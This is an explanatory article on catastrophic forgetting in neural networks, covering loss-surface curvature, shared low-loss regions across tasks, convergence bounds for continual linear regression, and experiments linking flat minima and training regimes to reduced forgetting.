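# Shared low-loss regions of neural networks and the prevention of forgetting

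## Forgetting, loss surfaces and curvature

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A small image classifier has thousands or millions of them, and a large language model can have hundreds of billions. Training means choosing the parameters so that the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the outputs fit, and gradient descent is the standard way to lower it. The algorithm starts from random parameter values and computes the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss changes with each parameter. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of the examples, so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

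Neural networks tend to forget when their training examples come in blocks. Suppose a network learns to read digits and then trains on photographs of animals. Each later step lowers the loss on animals without regard to the loss on digits, but changes parameters the network needs for both. The network usually ends up good at animals and bad at digits, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported it in 1989. French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that their network had mastered the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, but could answer none of them after 15 trials of practice on the sums with a two.

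Joint training, or training on the data of all the tasks at once, mostly avoids forgetting. The parameters it reaches, called the joint solution, are the standard of comparison for other solutions.

### Measuring forgetting

Forgetting is the rise in an old task's loss, or the fall in its accuracy, after training on something new. Experiments with many tasks usually report two averages. Write $a_{t,i}$ for the accuracy on task $i$ once the network has finished training on task $t$. After $T$ tasks, the average accuracy is

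$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{T,i}$$

and the average forgetting is

$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\ \max_{t<T}\,(a_{t,i}-a_{T,i}).$$

The second formula takes each old task's best accuracy at any earlier stage, subtracts its final accuracy, and averages the differences. The last task does not count, since nothing has come after it. Here is an invented run with three tasks:

| Accuracy on | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
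|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Task 2 | – | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Task 3 | – | – | 0.95 |

The average accuracy is (0.62 + 0.80 + 0.95)/3 = 0.79. Accuracy on task 1 has fallen by 0.30, from its peak of 0.92 to 0.62, and accuracy on task 2 has fallen by 0.14, so the average forgetting is 0.22. Accuracy on task 1 rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.92, while the network was learning task 2. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) measures forgetting from the peak to include such gains, which a comparison with the accuracy just after learning would miss.

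Low forgetting is easy to achieve on its own, since a network frozen after task 1 forgets nothing but also learns nothing new. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore measure intransigence alongside forgetting. Intransigence is the accuracy of a jointly trained network on the new task minus that of a sequentially trained network. A method has to keep both low, and average accuracy is a rough check on the two together.

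Accuracy changes only when a prediction flips, so it is a coarse measure for studying geometry, and the theory uses loss instead. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2020) defines the forgetting of task 1 as $L_1(w_2)-L_1(w_1)$, where $L_1$ is the loss on task 1, $w_1$ the parameters after training on it, and $w_2$ the parameters after training on task 2. A network's loss can rise considerably, as it assigns lower probability to the right answers, before its accuracy changes. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) defines forgetting by both loss and accuracy for this kind of experiment.

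### The loss as a surface

With only two parameters, $u$ and $v$, we can picture the loss as the height of a landscape above a flat map. Each point on the map is one setting of the parameters, and gradient descent moves downhill. A minimum is a point from which no small step leads lower. A real network's map has millions of dimensions or more, but the same definitions still apply.

Take a loss shaped like a long, narrow valley:

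$$L_1(u,v) = 50u^2 + 0.005v^2.$$

The loss has its minimum, zero, at (0, 0). Moving 0.5 from there along $u$ raises the loss to 12.5, while moving 5 along $v$, ten times as far, raises it only to 0.125. So $u$ is a sharp direction and $v$ is a flat one, and the distance the parameters move is a poor predictor of how much the loss rises.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures this curvature. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope along parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ changes. For the valley, it is a two-by-two matrix with 100 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Most valleys run diagonally to the parameter axes, so no single parameter lines up with the valley floor. The eigenvectors of the Hessian give the directions that do line up with it, and each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. A direction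 is sharp if its eigenvalue is large and positive, and flat if its eigenvalue is near zero. A negative eigenvalue means that the surface curves downwards in that direction, so the point is not a minimum. A flat minimum is one around which the loss rises slowly.

A task's low-loss region is the set of parameter settings at which its loss is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the region for this valley is an ellipse 0.2 wide and 20 long.

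### The spectrum of a trained network

The Hessian of a real network is too large to store; with 28 million parameters, it would have nearly 800 trillion entries. Researchers instead multiply it by chosen vectors, which they can do without forming the matrix. One way is to compute the gradient at two points slightly to either side of the current parameters along the vector, then divide the difference between the gradients by the distance between the points. The Lanczos algorithm then uses a modest number of these products to estimate the spectrum, or how the eigenvalues are distributed.

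Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, examined the Hessian's eigenvalues for an image classifier with 28 million parameters on several datasets. Most of the eigenvalues were at zero, which Papyan attributes to the network having far more parameters than training images (50,000). A few large eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest, roughly one per class. Some were negative even after hundreds of passes through the data, so "minimum" only approximately describes where training ends. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, also start from a division between many eigenvalues near zero and a few large ones, and find that the eigenvalues of well-trained networks follow a power law. This suggests that the eigenvalues decline gradually, with no obvious boundary between sharp and flat directions.

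The evidence for language models is newer and rougher. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and found a huge peak of eigenvalues close to zero. About one ten-billionth of the directions lay outside the peak. This estimate rests on only ten Lanczos steps, so the implied count of seven directions should not be taken literally. The numerical precision was also too low to show whether the eigenvalues in the peak were zero or merely small.

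The same measurements also found large negative eigenvalues, which are unexpected in a fully trained model. A test on Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, offers a partial explanation. The negative eigenvalues of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model disappeared when measured on a large enough sample of its training text, but persisted on Wikipedia text from outside the training set. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, again found large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model of about 120 billion parameters, though they call that plot only indicative. Large models thus still seem to have many flat directions, but the assumption that they sit at a minimum is less secure, at least when the "old task" is text other than the training data.

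### Overlapping regions

The methods in the later sections all build on the idea that each task has its own low-loss region. If the regions of two tasks overlap, some parameter settings work for both. Forgetting then happens because training on the new task moves the parameters out of the overlap, not because the network lacks room for both tasks. A training method that kept the parameters inside the overlap could in principle prevent it. The many near-zero eigenvalues make such an overlap plausible, since they leave many directions in which the parameters can move without raising the old task's loss much. They do not prove that it exists, because a direction that is harmless to the old task may also be useless for the new one.

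A second valley shows what leaving the overlap looks like. Let the new task have the loss

$$L_2(u,v) = 50(v-5)^2 + 0.005(u-3)^2,$$

with its minimum at (3, 5) and its flat direction along $u$. The two valleys cross near (0, 5), where the old loss is 0.125 and the new one 0.045, both well under the threshold of 0.5. Joint training would settle almost exactly there. Now start at the old minimum, (0, 0), and run gradient descent on the new loss alone with a learning rate of 0.01. The first step takes $v$ to 5 and barely moves $u$, so the parameters land in the shared low-loss region at once. But training goes on, and $u$ creeps towards 3. After about 300 steps the parameters have left the old task's region, and after 10,000 steps the old loss is around 180. All of that damage buys an improvement of less than 0.045 on the new task.

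The example's formulas were chosen to produce an overlap. Early researchers had reason to doubt that real networks would have one. French also described learning as a move from one point in weight space to another, but inferred that the space was full of "weight cliffs", where even a short move destroys what the network has learned. The support for this came from a network with nine weights, whose training time varied greatly with small changes in its starting point. That is indirect evidence about the loss around a solution, and a network with so few weights has hardly any directions in which they can change without raising the loss.

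### Benchmarks

Most of the controlled experiments use MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Researchers split these datasets into sequences of tasks in three common ways.

Each task in Permuted MNIST applies its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image and keeps the ten digit labels. The shuffling destroys the visible strokes, so the benchmark is artificial, and many researchers report results on it mainly for comparison with earlier work.

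Rotated MNIST turns all the images in a task by one fixed angle between 0 and 180 degrees. Rotation preserves strokes and loops, so the tasks have more in common, but they can also conflict because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

Split CIFAR-100 divides the 100 classes into 20 tasks of five classes each. Photographs in different tasks contain similar edges and textures, but each task has new labels.

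In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) give a baseline for 20 tasks, with a single pass through the data for nearly every task. They used a small network with two hidden layers for the digits and a slimmed-down ResNet18, a standard image classifier, for the photographs.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, plain SGD in sequence | Forgetting, plain SGD in sequence | Accuracy, joint training |
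|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 44.4% | 0.53 | 89.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | 46.3% | 0.52 | 89.8% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 40.4% | 0.31 | 68.8% |

The gap between the two accuracies, 28 to 45 percentage points, is the most that a method for preventing forgetting could be expected to recover. This limit is slightly uncertain, because the other 2020 paper, on training regimes, reports the same accuracies for plain SGD but accuracies 2.5 to 4 points lower for joint training.

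### Old data and task labels

In the strict version of the problem, the old examples are no longer available when the new task begins. A method can then keep only a summary of the old task, such as a copy of the old parameters, an estimate of the curvature around them, or a list of directions to avoid. It can also prepare for the new task by steering the old task's training to a flat minimum.

Replay relaxes the rule by mixing stored or generated examples of old tasks into the training on a new one. The store can be tiny. In the 20-task experiments above, the methods with a store kept one example per class per task, for a total of 200 images on each digit benchmark and 100 on Split CIFAR-100. For cases where no real examples remain, Anthony Robins proposed in 1995 to feed random inputs to the old network, record its outputs, and train on these pairs alongside the new data. French judged this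 effective, though less so than rehearsing the real examples. People who adapt someone else's language model are often close to the strict case. Granziol and Juarev, for instance, did not know what data the OpenAI model they measured had been trained on.

It matters as much whether the network receives the task label at test time. Suppose the ten MNIST digits are split into five tasks of two digits each, and the trained network is shown an 8. In the multi-head setting, it receives the task label and only has to choose between 8 and 9. In the single-head setting, it receives no label and has to choose among all ten digits, so it must tell an 8 from a 3 although it never saw the two in the same task. Chaudhry and colleagues regard the single-head setting as much harder and closer to practice. Even parameters in a shared low-loss region may confuse an 8 with a 3 in this setting if each task's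 loss compares only the two digits of that task.

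## When a region that is good for every task exists

Whether several tasks share a low-loss region depends partly on how many parameters the network has and how many training examples it must fit. To fit one example exactly, the parameters must satisfy one equation for each of the network's outputs. If there are more parameters than equations across all the tasks, the parameters can usually vary while still satisfying every equation.

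Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, made this precise for the squared loss, which adds up the squared differences between outputs and labels. Let a network have $n$ parameters, $b$ outputs and $N$ training examples, with $n$ larger than $bN$. Its exact minimisers, the settings at which the loss is zero, then generically form a manifold of dimension

$$n - bN,$$

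if there are any. A manifold is a smooth surface of any dimension. "Generically" means that the result may require a change to the labels, but that an arbitrarily small change is enough.

The reasoning resembles school geometry, where one equation in three unknowns usually describes a surface, two surfaces usually meet in a curve, and a third cuts that curve at isolated points. Each equation removes one dimension unless the surfaces happen to touch without crossing. A tiny change to the labels gets rid of such coincidences.

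The same count applies to several tasks, because their examples together form one large training set. If a network has 1,000,000 parameters and 10 outputs, and each task has 20,000 examples, then each task adds 200,000 equations. The set of exact minimisers for the first task has 800,000 dimensions, and the subset that also fits the second has 600,000. Five tasks leave isolated points at best, and a sixth would generically leave no exact minimiser shared by all of them.

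Cooper also shows that, at a typical point of the manifold, the Hessian has $bN$ positive eigenvalues and the rest are zero. This fits the large peak at zero that Papyan measured, but Papyan found only about one large eigenvalue per class, far fewer than one per equation. Cooper's result gives the number of positive eigenvalues but not their size, so many of the directions that the equations rule out may be almost flat in practice.

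The phrase "if there are any" matters because exact minimisers may not exist. Cooper guarantees them only when the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, even for a network with a single output. For the first two tasks above, that means at least 40,000 units, which leaves only 25 parameters per unit. Whether an ordinary network can fit all its tasks therefore has to be tested by experiment.

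### Limits of the count

The count applies only to exact minimisers, so it underestimates how many tasks can share a good but imperfect solution. A low-loss region with a threshold above zero has all $n$ dimensions, because a small enough step in any direction keeps the loss under the threshold. The two valleys in the previous section share no minimiser, but their low-loss regions overlap. A sixth task would make it impossible to fit every task perfectly, but the network might still fit them all well.

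Real tasks also share structure, whereas the count treats each example as an independent equation. If task 2 repeated the examples of task 1, it would add no equations. But similarity can also make tasks incompatible. If two tasks give the same image different labels, no number of extra parameters will fit both. Rotated MNIST comes close to this because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. Cooper excludes this case by assuming that all inputs differ.

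Most classifiers are trained with a cross-entropy loss instead of a squared one. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label. It approaches zero as the network becomes more confident in that label but never reaches it, so the loss has no exact minimisers. A natural substitute is the set of parameter settings that classify every training example correctly by at least a fixed margin. Inequalities define this set, so it usually has as many dimensions as the full parameter space. The question is then whether the sets for different tasks intersect.

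The dimension of the shared manifold also does not determine how far it is from the first task's solution. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their weights, leaves a network's outputs unchanged, so a solution with a layer of 100 units can have about $10^{158}$ equivalent copies scattered across parameter space. Joint training from a fresh start may end near a distant copy of a shared solution even if another copy is close to the first task's solution.

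### Keeping every solution

Suppose the tasks do share at least one exact minimiser. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, describe a procedure that is then certain never to forget. It starts with $K_0$, the set of all parameter settings. After each task it keeps

$$K_t = \underset{w \in K_{t-1}}{\arg\min}\ L_t(w),$$

the members of the previous set with the lowest loss on the new task. Since at least one member of $K_{t-1}$ minimises the new loss outright, $K_t$ contains exactly the settings that minimise every loss so far. It is the intersection of the tasks' sets of minimisers.

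The procedure gives the same result as joint training. If at least one setting minimises every task's loss, then the settings that minimise the sum of the losses are exactly those that minimise each loss separately. This holds for any positive weights on the tasks.

Peng and colleagues call the learner "ideal" because it stores the entire set of minimisers, which nobody can yet do for a deep network. But storing only some of them is risky. If an algorithm keeps half of task 1's minimisers, and the ones that also minimise task 2's loss are all in the discarded half, it has no record that those points suit task 1. It will either conclude that no shared solution exists or pick a minimiser of task 2 that is bad for task 1. Plain sequential training is an extreme case, since it keeps a single point from a manifold that may have 800,000 dimensions.

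A learner can more compactly store the set of parameters that are good for every old task. All the old data and the loss functions determine this set, and keeping them amounts to complete replay. In linear regression, one solution and a basis for the null space of the old inputs are enough. That null space can only shrink as tasks arrive, so the storage does not grow.

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion without assuming a shared solution. They allow any yes-or-no test of whether a parameter setting is acceptable for a task. If the test is whether the loss is below a threshold, the acceptable settings are the task's low-loss region. An optimal algorithm must finish each task with parameters that pass the tests for all tasks so far.

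Such an algorithm could decide whether a collection of sets has a point in common. This problem is NP-complete in general, so optimal continual learning is NP-hard. No known method solves every case without the running time becoming unmanageable as the problem grows. Knoblauch and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, an optimal algorithm needs "perfect memory". It must store at least one representative of each group of parameter settings that are equivalent under their test. They suggest that this explains why replay tends to beat methods that only penalise changes to the parameters. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem applies only to algorithms that never fail, and all the algorithms compared in the experiments fail to some degree.

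The two results are compatible. Peng and colleagues point out that the hard part is checking whether the intersection is empty, and their assumption of a shared minimiser guarantees that it is not. They still have to find a point in the intersection, which is easy for linear regression but can be very difficult for deep networks.

### Linear regression

A linear regression model predicts each label as a weighted sum of the inputs, $w \cdot x$. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) study tasks with fewer independent examples than parameters, so each task has infinitely many exact solutions. They assume that at least one setting of the weights, $w^*$, solves all the tasks.

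The solutions to a single task form a flat set, such as a line or a plane. Gradient descent moves the parameters only along combinations of the task's own inputs, and so it ends at the nearest point of this set. In other words, learning a task projects the parameters onto its solution space:

$$w_t - w^* = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^*).$$

$P_t$ projects onto the null space of task $t$'s inputs, the directions that leave the task's predictions unchanged. A projection never makes a vector longer, so training on a task cannot move the parameters further from the joint solution, although performance on old tasks can still get worse.

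A model with two parameters is enough to show this. Task 1 has one example, with input (1, 0) and label 1. Task 2 also has one example, with input $(\cos t, \sin t)$ and label $\cos t + \sin t$, where $t$ is the angle between the two inputs. Setting the parameters to (1, 1) solves both tasks.

Training starts at (0, 0), and task 1 takes the parameters to (1, 0). The prediction for task 2 is then $\cos t$, which is too low by $\sin t$. Training on task 2 corrects this by moving the parameters a distance of $\sin t$ along that task's input, to

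$$(1 + \sin t\cos t,\ \sin^2 t).$$

The prediction for task 1 is now wrong by $\sin t\cos t$, so its squared loss has risen from zero to $(\sin t\cos t)^2$. The loss is highest at 45 degrees, where it reaches 0.25. At 10 or 80 degrees it is 0.03, and at 0 or 90 degrees there is no forgetting.

Training could have avoided all of this forgetting. The second parameter has no effect on task 1, so moving along the second axis alone, from (1, 0) to (1, 1), would have solved task 2 without raising the loss on task 1. Gradient descent takes a shorter route. At 45 degrees, it travels 0.71, compared with 1 along the axis. It ends closer to the joint solution than it started, at a distance of 0.71 instead of 1, even though the loss on task 1 has gone up. To move only along the second axis, an algorithm has to store the direction of task 1's input, which is the idea behind orthogonal gradient descent.

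With more examples per task, each task's inputs span a subspace, and principal angles describe how the two subspaces are oriented relative to each other. Evron and colleagues prove that learning one task and then the other causes no forgetting, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. Forgetting after a single pass therefore requires at least one angle in between, which means the tasks' inputs are partially similar.

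Repeating the tasks changes which angle is worst, because similar tasks interfere less at first, but their interference takes many more rounds to remove. In the two-parameter example, each further round of task 1 and task 2 multiplies the loss on task 1 by $\cos^4 t$. After ten rounds, the loss has fallen from 0.25 to less than a millionth at 45 degrees, but only from 0.029 to 0.017 at 10 degrees.

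### The order of the tasks

In a longer sequence, the existence of a joint solution does not by itself prevent forgetting, because plain training may not reach it. Evron and colleagues construct sequences of $k$ tasks, each seen once, for which the average loss on the tasks seen approaches its largest possible value as $k$ grows. Neighbouring tasks in these sequences are very similar, so each one moves the parameters only slightly closer to the joint solution, yet the last task is almost perpendicular to most of the earlier ones.

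Forgetting fades if the same tasks keep returning. Theorists describe how quickly it fades by bounding the worst-case forgetting after $k$ steps, where a step is training on one task until its loss is zero. The bounds below omit constants and a factor for the scale of the data and of the joint solution.

For $T$ tasks in a fixed cycle, the 2022 analysis gives upper bounds of $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ and, with $n$ parameters, $T^2n/k$. It also gives a lower bound of $T^2/k$, so some collections of tasks cause that much forgetting. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) lists in its comparison of results a later upper bound of $T^3/k$, which does not depend on the number of parameters.

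If each task has only one example, sequential training is the same as the Kaczmarz method, a 1937 procedure for solving a system of linear equations one equation at a time. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) improves the analysis of this case with a bound that depends on the correlations between the inputs. The bound falls to zero after one cycle if the inputs are all perpendicular or all parallel, which agrees with the result for two tasks. For strongly correlated inputs, it is of order $T^3/k$.

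Random order gives better guarantees. The 2022 bound for tasks drawn at random was roughly $n/k$, which does not grow with the number of tasks but is of little use for a model with millions of parameters. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues proved a bound of $k^{-1/4}$, the first that depends on neither the number of tasks nor the number of parameters. They proved a similar bound for tasks that each appear only once in random order, so repetition is not essential if the sequence is long enough.

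Three improvements followed within 14 months. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) gave a bound of $k^{-1/2}$, and *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) gave $k^{-3/4}$. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, then reached $1/k$ for the Kaczmarz method. The difference is large, even if the step counts below ignore constants:

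| Date | Bound on forgetting, random order | Steps until the bound falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $k^{-1/4}$ | 100,000,000 |
| July 2025 | $k^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
| April 2026 | $k^{-3/4}$ | about 460 |
| June 2026 | $1/k$ | 100 |

AI models found the last of these proofs. Dereziński and Dong had previously reduced the problem to an inequality that could not have given an exponent above 0.753. Google's Gemini then suggested a connection to functional analysis but could not complete the argument. ChatGPT supplied a proof, which Dereziński and Dong verified. In October, Schliserman and Koren (2026) found a simpler argument in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* and applied it to forgetting in linear regression generally. The rate cannot be improved for plain training, because forgetting does occur at a rate of $1/k$ on some collections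 of tasks.

*Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) achieved the same rate a year earlier by combining random order with a regularisation term whose strength increases during the sequence.

Choosing the task order deliberately can cause more forgetting than choosing it at random. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) examines rules that use the current parameters to select the next task. On some collections of tasks, a single pass in such an order causes catastrophic forgetting, however many tasks there are, while a random order does not. One of these collections uses a model with only three parameters.

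The guarantees for random order are compatible with the baselines in the previous section, where plain SGD forgot heavily on Permuted MNIST even though the shuffles were random. That experiment had only 20 tasks, and a bound of $1/k$ with its constants restored still allows a lot of forgetting after 20 steps. The experiment also used nonlinear networks, while the guarantees are for linear models. Linear results carry over to extremely wide networks whose outputs change almost linearly with the parameters during training, but ordinary networks can behave quite differently.

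*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) studies deep classifiers trained with a very weak penalty on parameter movement, assuming that some setting of the parameters classifies the examples of all the tasks correctly. Learning a task still amounts to a projection, this time onto the set of parameters that classify its examples with a fixed margin. For a linear model this set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), so projecting onto it cannot take the parameters further from a shared solution. For a deep network the set need not be convex, so a projection can take the parameters further away, and forgetting can be catastrophic with just four parameters and two tasks. Schliserman and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the network, training on the tasks in cyclic or random order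 converges to a shared solution if it starts close enough to one.

### Conflicting tasks

Many tasks have no exact solution in common. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $u$, and two tasks have losses $u^2$ and $(u-1)^2$. No value of $u$ makes both losses zero. Every value from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other value lowers one loss without raising the other. The midpoint gives each task a loss of 0.25, so the tasks have a shared low-loss region if the threshold for low loss is above 0.25, and none if it is lower.

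Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu (2026), in *PMF-CL*, designed the "Pareto-minimal-forgetting continual learner" for tasks that share no minimiser. They measure forgetting as the amount by which a task's loss exceeds the lowest value it could have on its own. Some forgetting is then unavoidable, and the learner can only choose how to distribute it among the tasks. It does this by giving each task a weight $\alpha_t$ and minimising the weighted sum of the losses. When the tasks do share a minimiser, the trade-off disappears and any positive weights lead to the ideal learner's solutions.

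If the weights are proportional to the number of examples, the result is the joint solution. This choice is convenient, but it favors tasks with more examples. Suppose the first task above has 20,000 examples and the second has 5,000. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, and $u$ settles at 0.2. The first task's loss is 0.04 and the second's is 0.64.

To find the compromise without the old data, the algorithm needs enough information to reconstruct the old losses. For a linear regression task with $r$ independent examples, Nair and colleagues show that $nr - r(r-3)/2$ numbers suffice and that no smaller summary will do. It is also possible to merge all the old tasks into one matrix. Write $H_t$ for the Hessian of task $t$, and let $A_k$ be the sum of $\alpha_t H_t$ over the first $k$ tasks. When task $k$ arrives, the algorithm finds that task's own minimiser, $\hat{w}_k$, and solves

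$$A_k\,(w_k - w_{k-1}) = \alpha_k H_k\,(\hat{w}_k - w_{k-1})$$

for the new parameters $w_k$. Along a direction in which the old tasks are sharply curved, $A_k$ is large and the parameters hardly move. Along a direction that is flat for all the old tasks but not for the new one, they can move all the way to the new task's minimiser.

For quadratic losses this is exact, and the order of the tasks does not affect the result. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that, with weights proportional to the number of examples, their update for linear regression is the same as recursive least squares, which statisticians have used since 1950. Their contribution is to connect this method to trade-offs between tasks and to the question of what a learner must remember.

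The memory required grows with the square of the number of parameters, though not with the number of tasks. A network with a million parameters would need a matrix of $10^{12}$ entries. Cross-entropy is also difficult to handle because its curvature varies with the parameters. Nair and colleagues replace each task's loss with a quadratic function that is never below it, then find the best compromise between these quadratics. This gives an upper bound on forgetting rather than an optimal trade-off, and the bound can be loose because a single quadratic has to be at or above the loss at every setting of the parameters. They work this out for linear classifiers and leave deep networks to future research.

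## How curvature determines how much is forgotten

A shared solution helps little if training on the new task ends far from it. How much performance on the old task then drops depends on how far the parameters have moved and how steeply the old task's loss rises in that direction. A standard approximation from calculus combines the two in one formula.

### The second-order formula

As before, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the parameters after the old task and after the new one. The displacement is $\Delta = w_2 - w_1$. A Taylor expansion estimates the old loss at $w_2$ from its derivatives at $w_1$:

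$$L_1(w_2) \approx L_1(w_1) + g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the old loss at $w_1$ and $H$ is its Hessian there. The middle term gives the effect of the slope, and the last term the effect of the curvature. At a minimum the slope is zero, so if training on the old task has converged, the middle term drops out. Subtracting $L_1(w_1)$ from both sides leaves the forgetting:

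$$F = L_1(w_2) - L_1(w_1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta.$$

To separate distance from direction, write the displacement as its length $\|\Delta\|$ times a vector $u$ of length 1. Then

$$F \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\; u^\top H u.$$

The factor $u^\top H u$ is the directional curvature. It is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared cosine of the angle between its eigenvector and the displacement.

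Suppose the eigenvalues are 10 and 0.01. A displacement of length 1 causes forgetting of 5 in the sharp direction but only 0.005 in the flat direction. A displacement of the same length just 10 degrees off the flat direction causes forgetting of 0.16, about 30 times as much as one exactly along it. Doubling the length of any displacement quadruples the forgetting.

An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers it averages, so the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, gives an upper bound:

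$$F \lesssim \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\Delta\|^2.$$

The bound is exact only when the parameters move along the sharpest direction. In the example, it is 5 for every displacement of length 1, which is a thousand times the true value along the flat direction.

### The flat-minimum hypothesis

In 2020 Mirzadeh and colleagues used this bound to argue that a network forgets less if training on each task ends in a flatter minimum. They trained small networks on two tasks from Permuted or Rotated MNIST, varying the learning rate, the batch size, the random seed and other settings. All the networks reached roughly 90% accuracy on the second task, but those with a higher bound tended to forget more of the first.

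A further experiment on Permuted MNIST compared a "stable" way of training with a "plastic" one, in all four combinations over two tasks. The bound in this table is calculated from the average eigenvalue and displacement:

| Task 1 | Task 2 | Largest eigenvalue, task 1 | Length of displacement | Bound | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 2.19 | 73.1 | 5,850 | 1.61 |
| Stable | Plastic | 2.21 | 174.4 | 33,600 | 4.77 |
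| Plastic | Stable | 7.72 | 74.7 | 21,500 | 12.45 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 7.73 | 178.4 | 123,000 | 19.37 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues give no unit for their forgetting figures. Their symbol stands for a rise in loss, but a rise of 19 would be very large for a digit classifier, since guessing uniformly among ten digits gives a cross-entropy of 2.3. The figures may be percentage points of accuracy.

The curvature depended almost entirely on how the network trained on task 1, and the displacement almost entirely on how it trained on task 2. When the eigenvalue was 3.5 times smaller, forgetting was four to eight times lower. When the displacement was 2.4 times shorter, forgetting fell only by a factor of 1.6 to 3, although the formula predicts an almost sixfold drop if the directional curvature stays the same. The bound therefore puts the two mixed runs in the wrong order. It also can't be used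 to estimate the amount of forgetting, because even its lowest value is far above any plausible rise in loss.

Stable training differed from plastic training in three ways. It switched off hidden units at random with probability 0.25 during training (dropout), multiplied the learning rate by 0.4 after each task, and used batches of 16 images instead of 256. A network trained this way throughout has both flatter minima and shorter displacements, so its low forgetting cannot be attributed to flatness alone.

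Some of these choices both lower the curvature and shorten the displacement. Dropout lowers the curvature and also keeps the weights small, which brings successive solutions closer to zero and so to each other. A high initial learning rate makes a flat minimum more likely, and the later decay shortens the steps on new tasks. Flatness can itself shorten the displacement. If training stops once the loss is within some tolerance of the minimum, it can stop further from a flat minimum than from a sharp one, and possibly closer to where it started. This effect fades as training further reduces the loss on the new task.

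### Stable SGD on 20 tasks

Mirzadeh and colleagues then tried the stable recipe, called Stable SGD, on the 20-task benchmarks. They compared its final average accuracy with plain SGD, joint training and two methods that store old examples:

| Benchmark | Plain SGD | Better method with stored examples | Stable SGD | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 44.4% | 72.4% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
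| Rotated MNIST | 46.3% | 69.2% | 70.8% | 87.3% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 40.4% | 50.7% | 59.9% | 64.8% |

Stable SGD closed 60 to 85% of the gap between plain SGD and joint training without keeping anything from the old tasks. Average forgetting was 0.08 to 0.10, compared with 0.31 to 0.53 for plain SGD. It also combines well with other methods. On Rotated MNIST, adding it to replay raised accuracy from 69.2% to 78.2%.

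These gains are large for such simple changes, but they are weak evidence that flatter minima were the cause. Plain SGD already used batches of 10, the smallest size considered, so the gains must come from dropout and the learning rate. Stable SGD started with a learning rate of 0.1 and multiplied it by 0.8 after each task. Its rate was below plain SGD's constant 0.01 by the twelfth task and about 0.0014 by the twentieth. At such low rates the network could move only a little, whatever the shape of its minima. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques may reduce forgetting for other reasons.

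### Sharpness and the size of a network

*The Importance of Being Lazy* looked for the same correlation in networks whose parameters move too far for the quadratic approximation to be reliable. Its main experiments trained ResNets on five tasks of two CIFAR-10 classes each. The networks varied in width and in a setting called $\gamma_0$, which controls how much their internal features change during training. When $\gamma_0$ is near zero, training is "lazy" and the features hardly change, while at 1 it is "rich" and they change a lot.

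Forgetting stayed low up to a $\gamma_0$ of about 0.1 and then rose sharply. Wider networks forgot less below this threshold but not above it, which helps explain why earlier researchers had disagreed about whether larger networks forget less. Final average accuracy was highest near the threshold, because the laziest networks forgot little but also learned each task less well. The best $\gamma_0$ was the same at every width, so it could be tuned on a small network and used on a large one.

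This optimum depends on the tasks, and more similar tasks allowed more feature learning. With 40 classes per task on Tiny ImageNet, forgetting even fell again at high $\gamma_0$, apparently because the features learned on the first task were good enough for the later ones.

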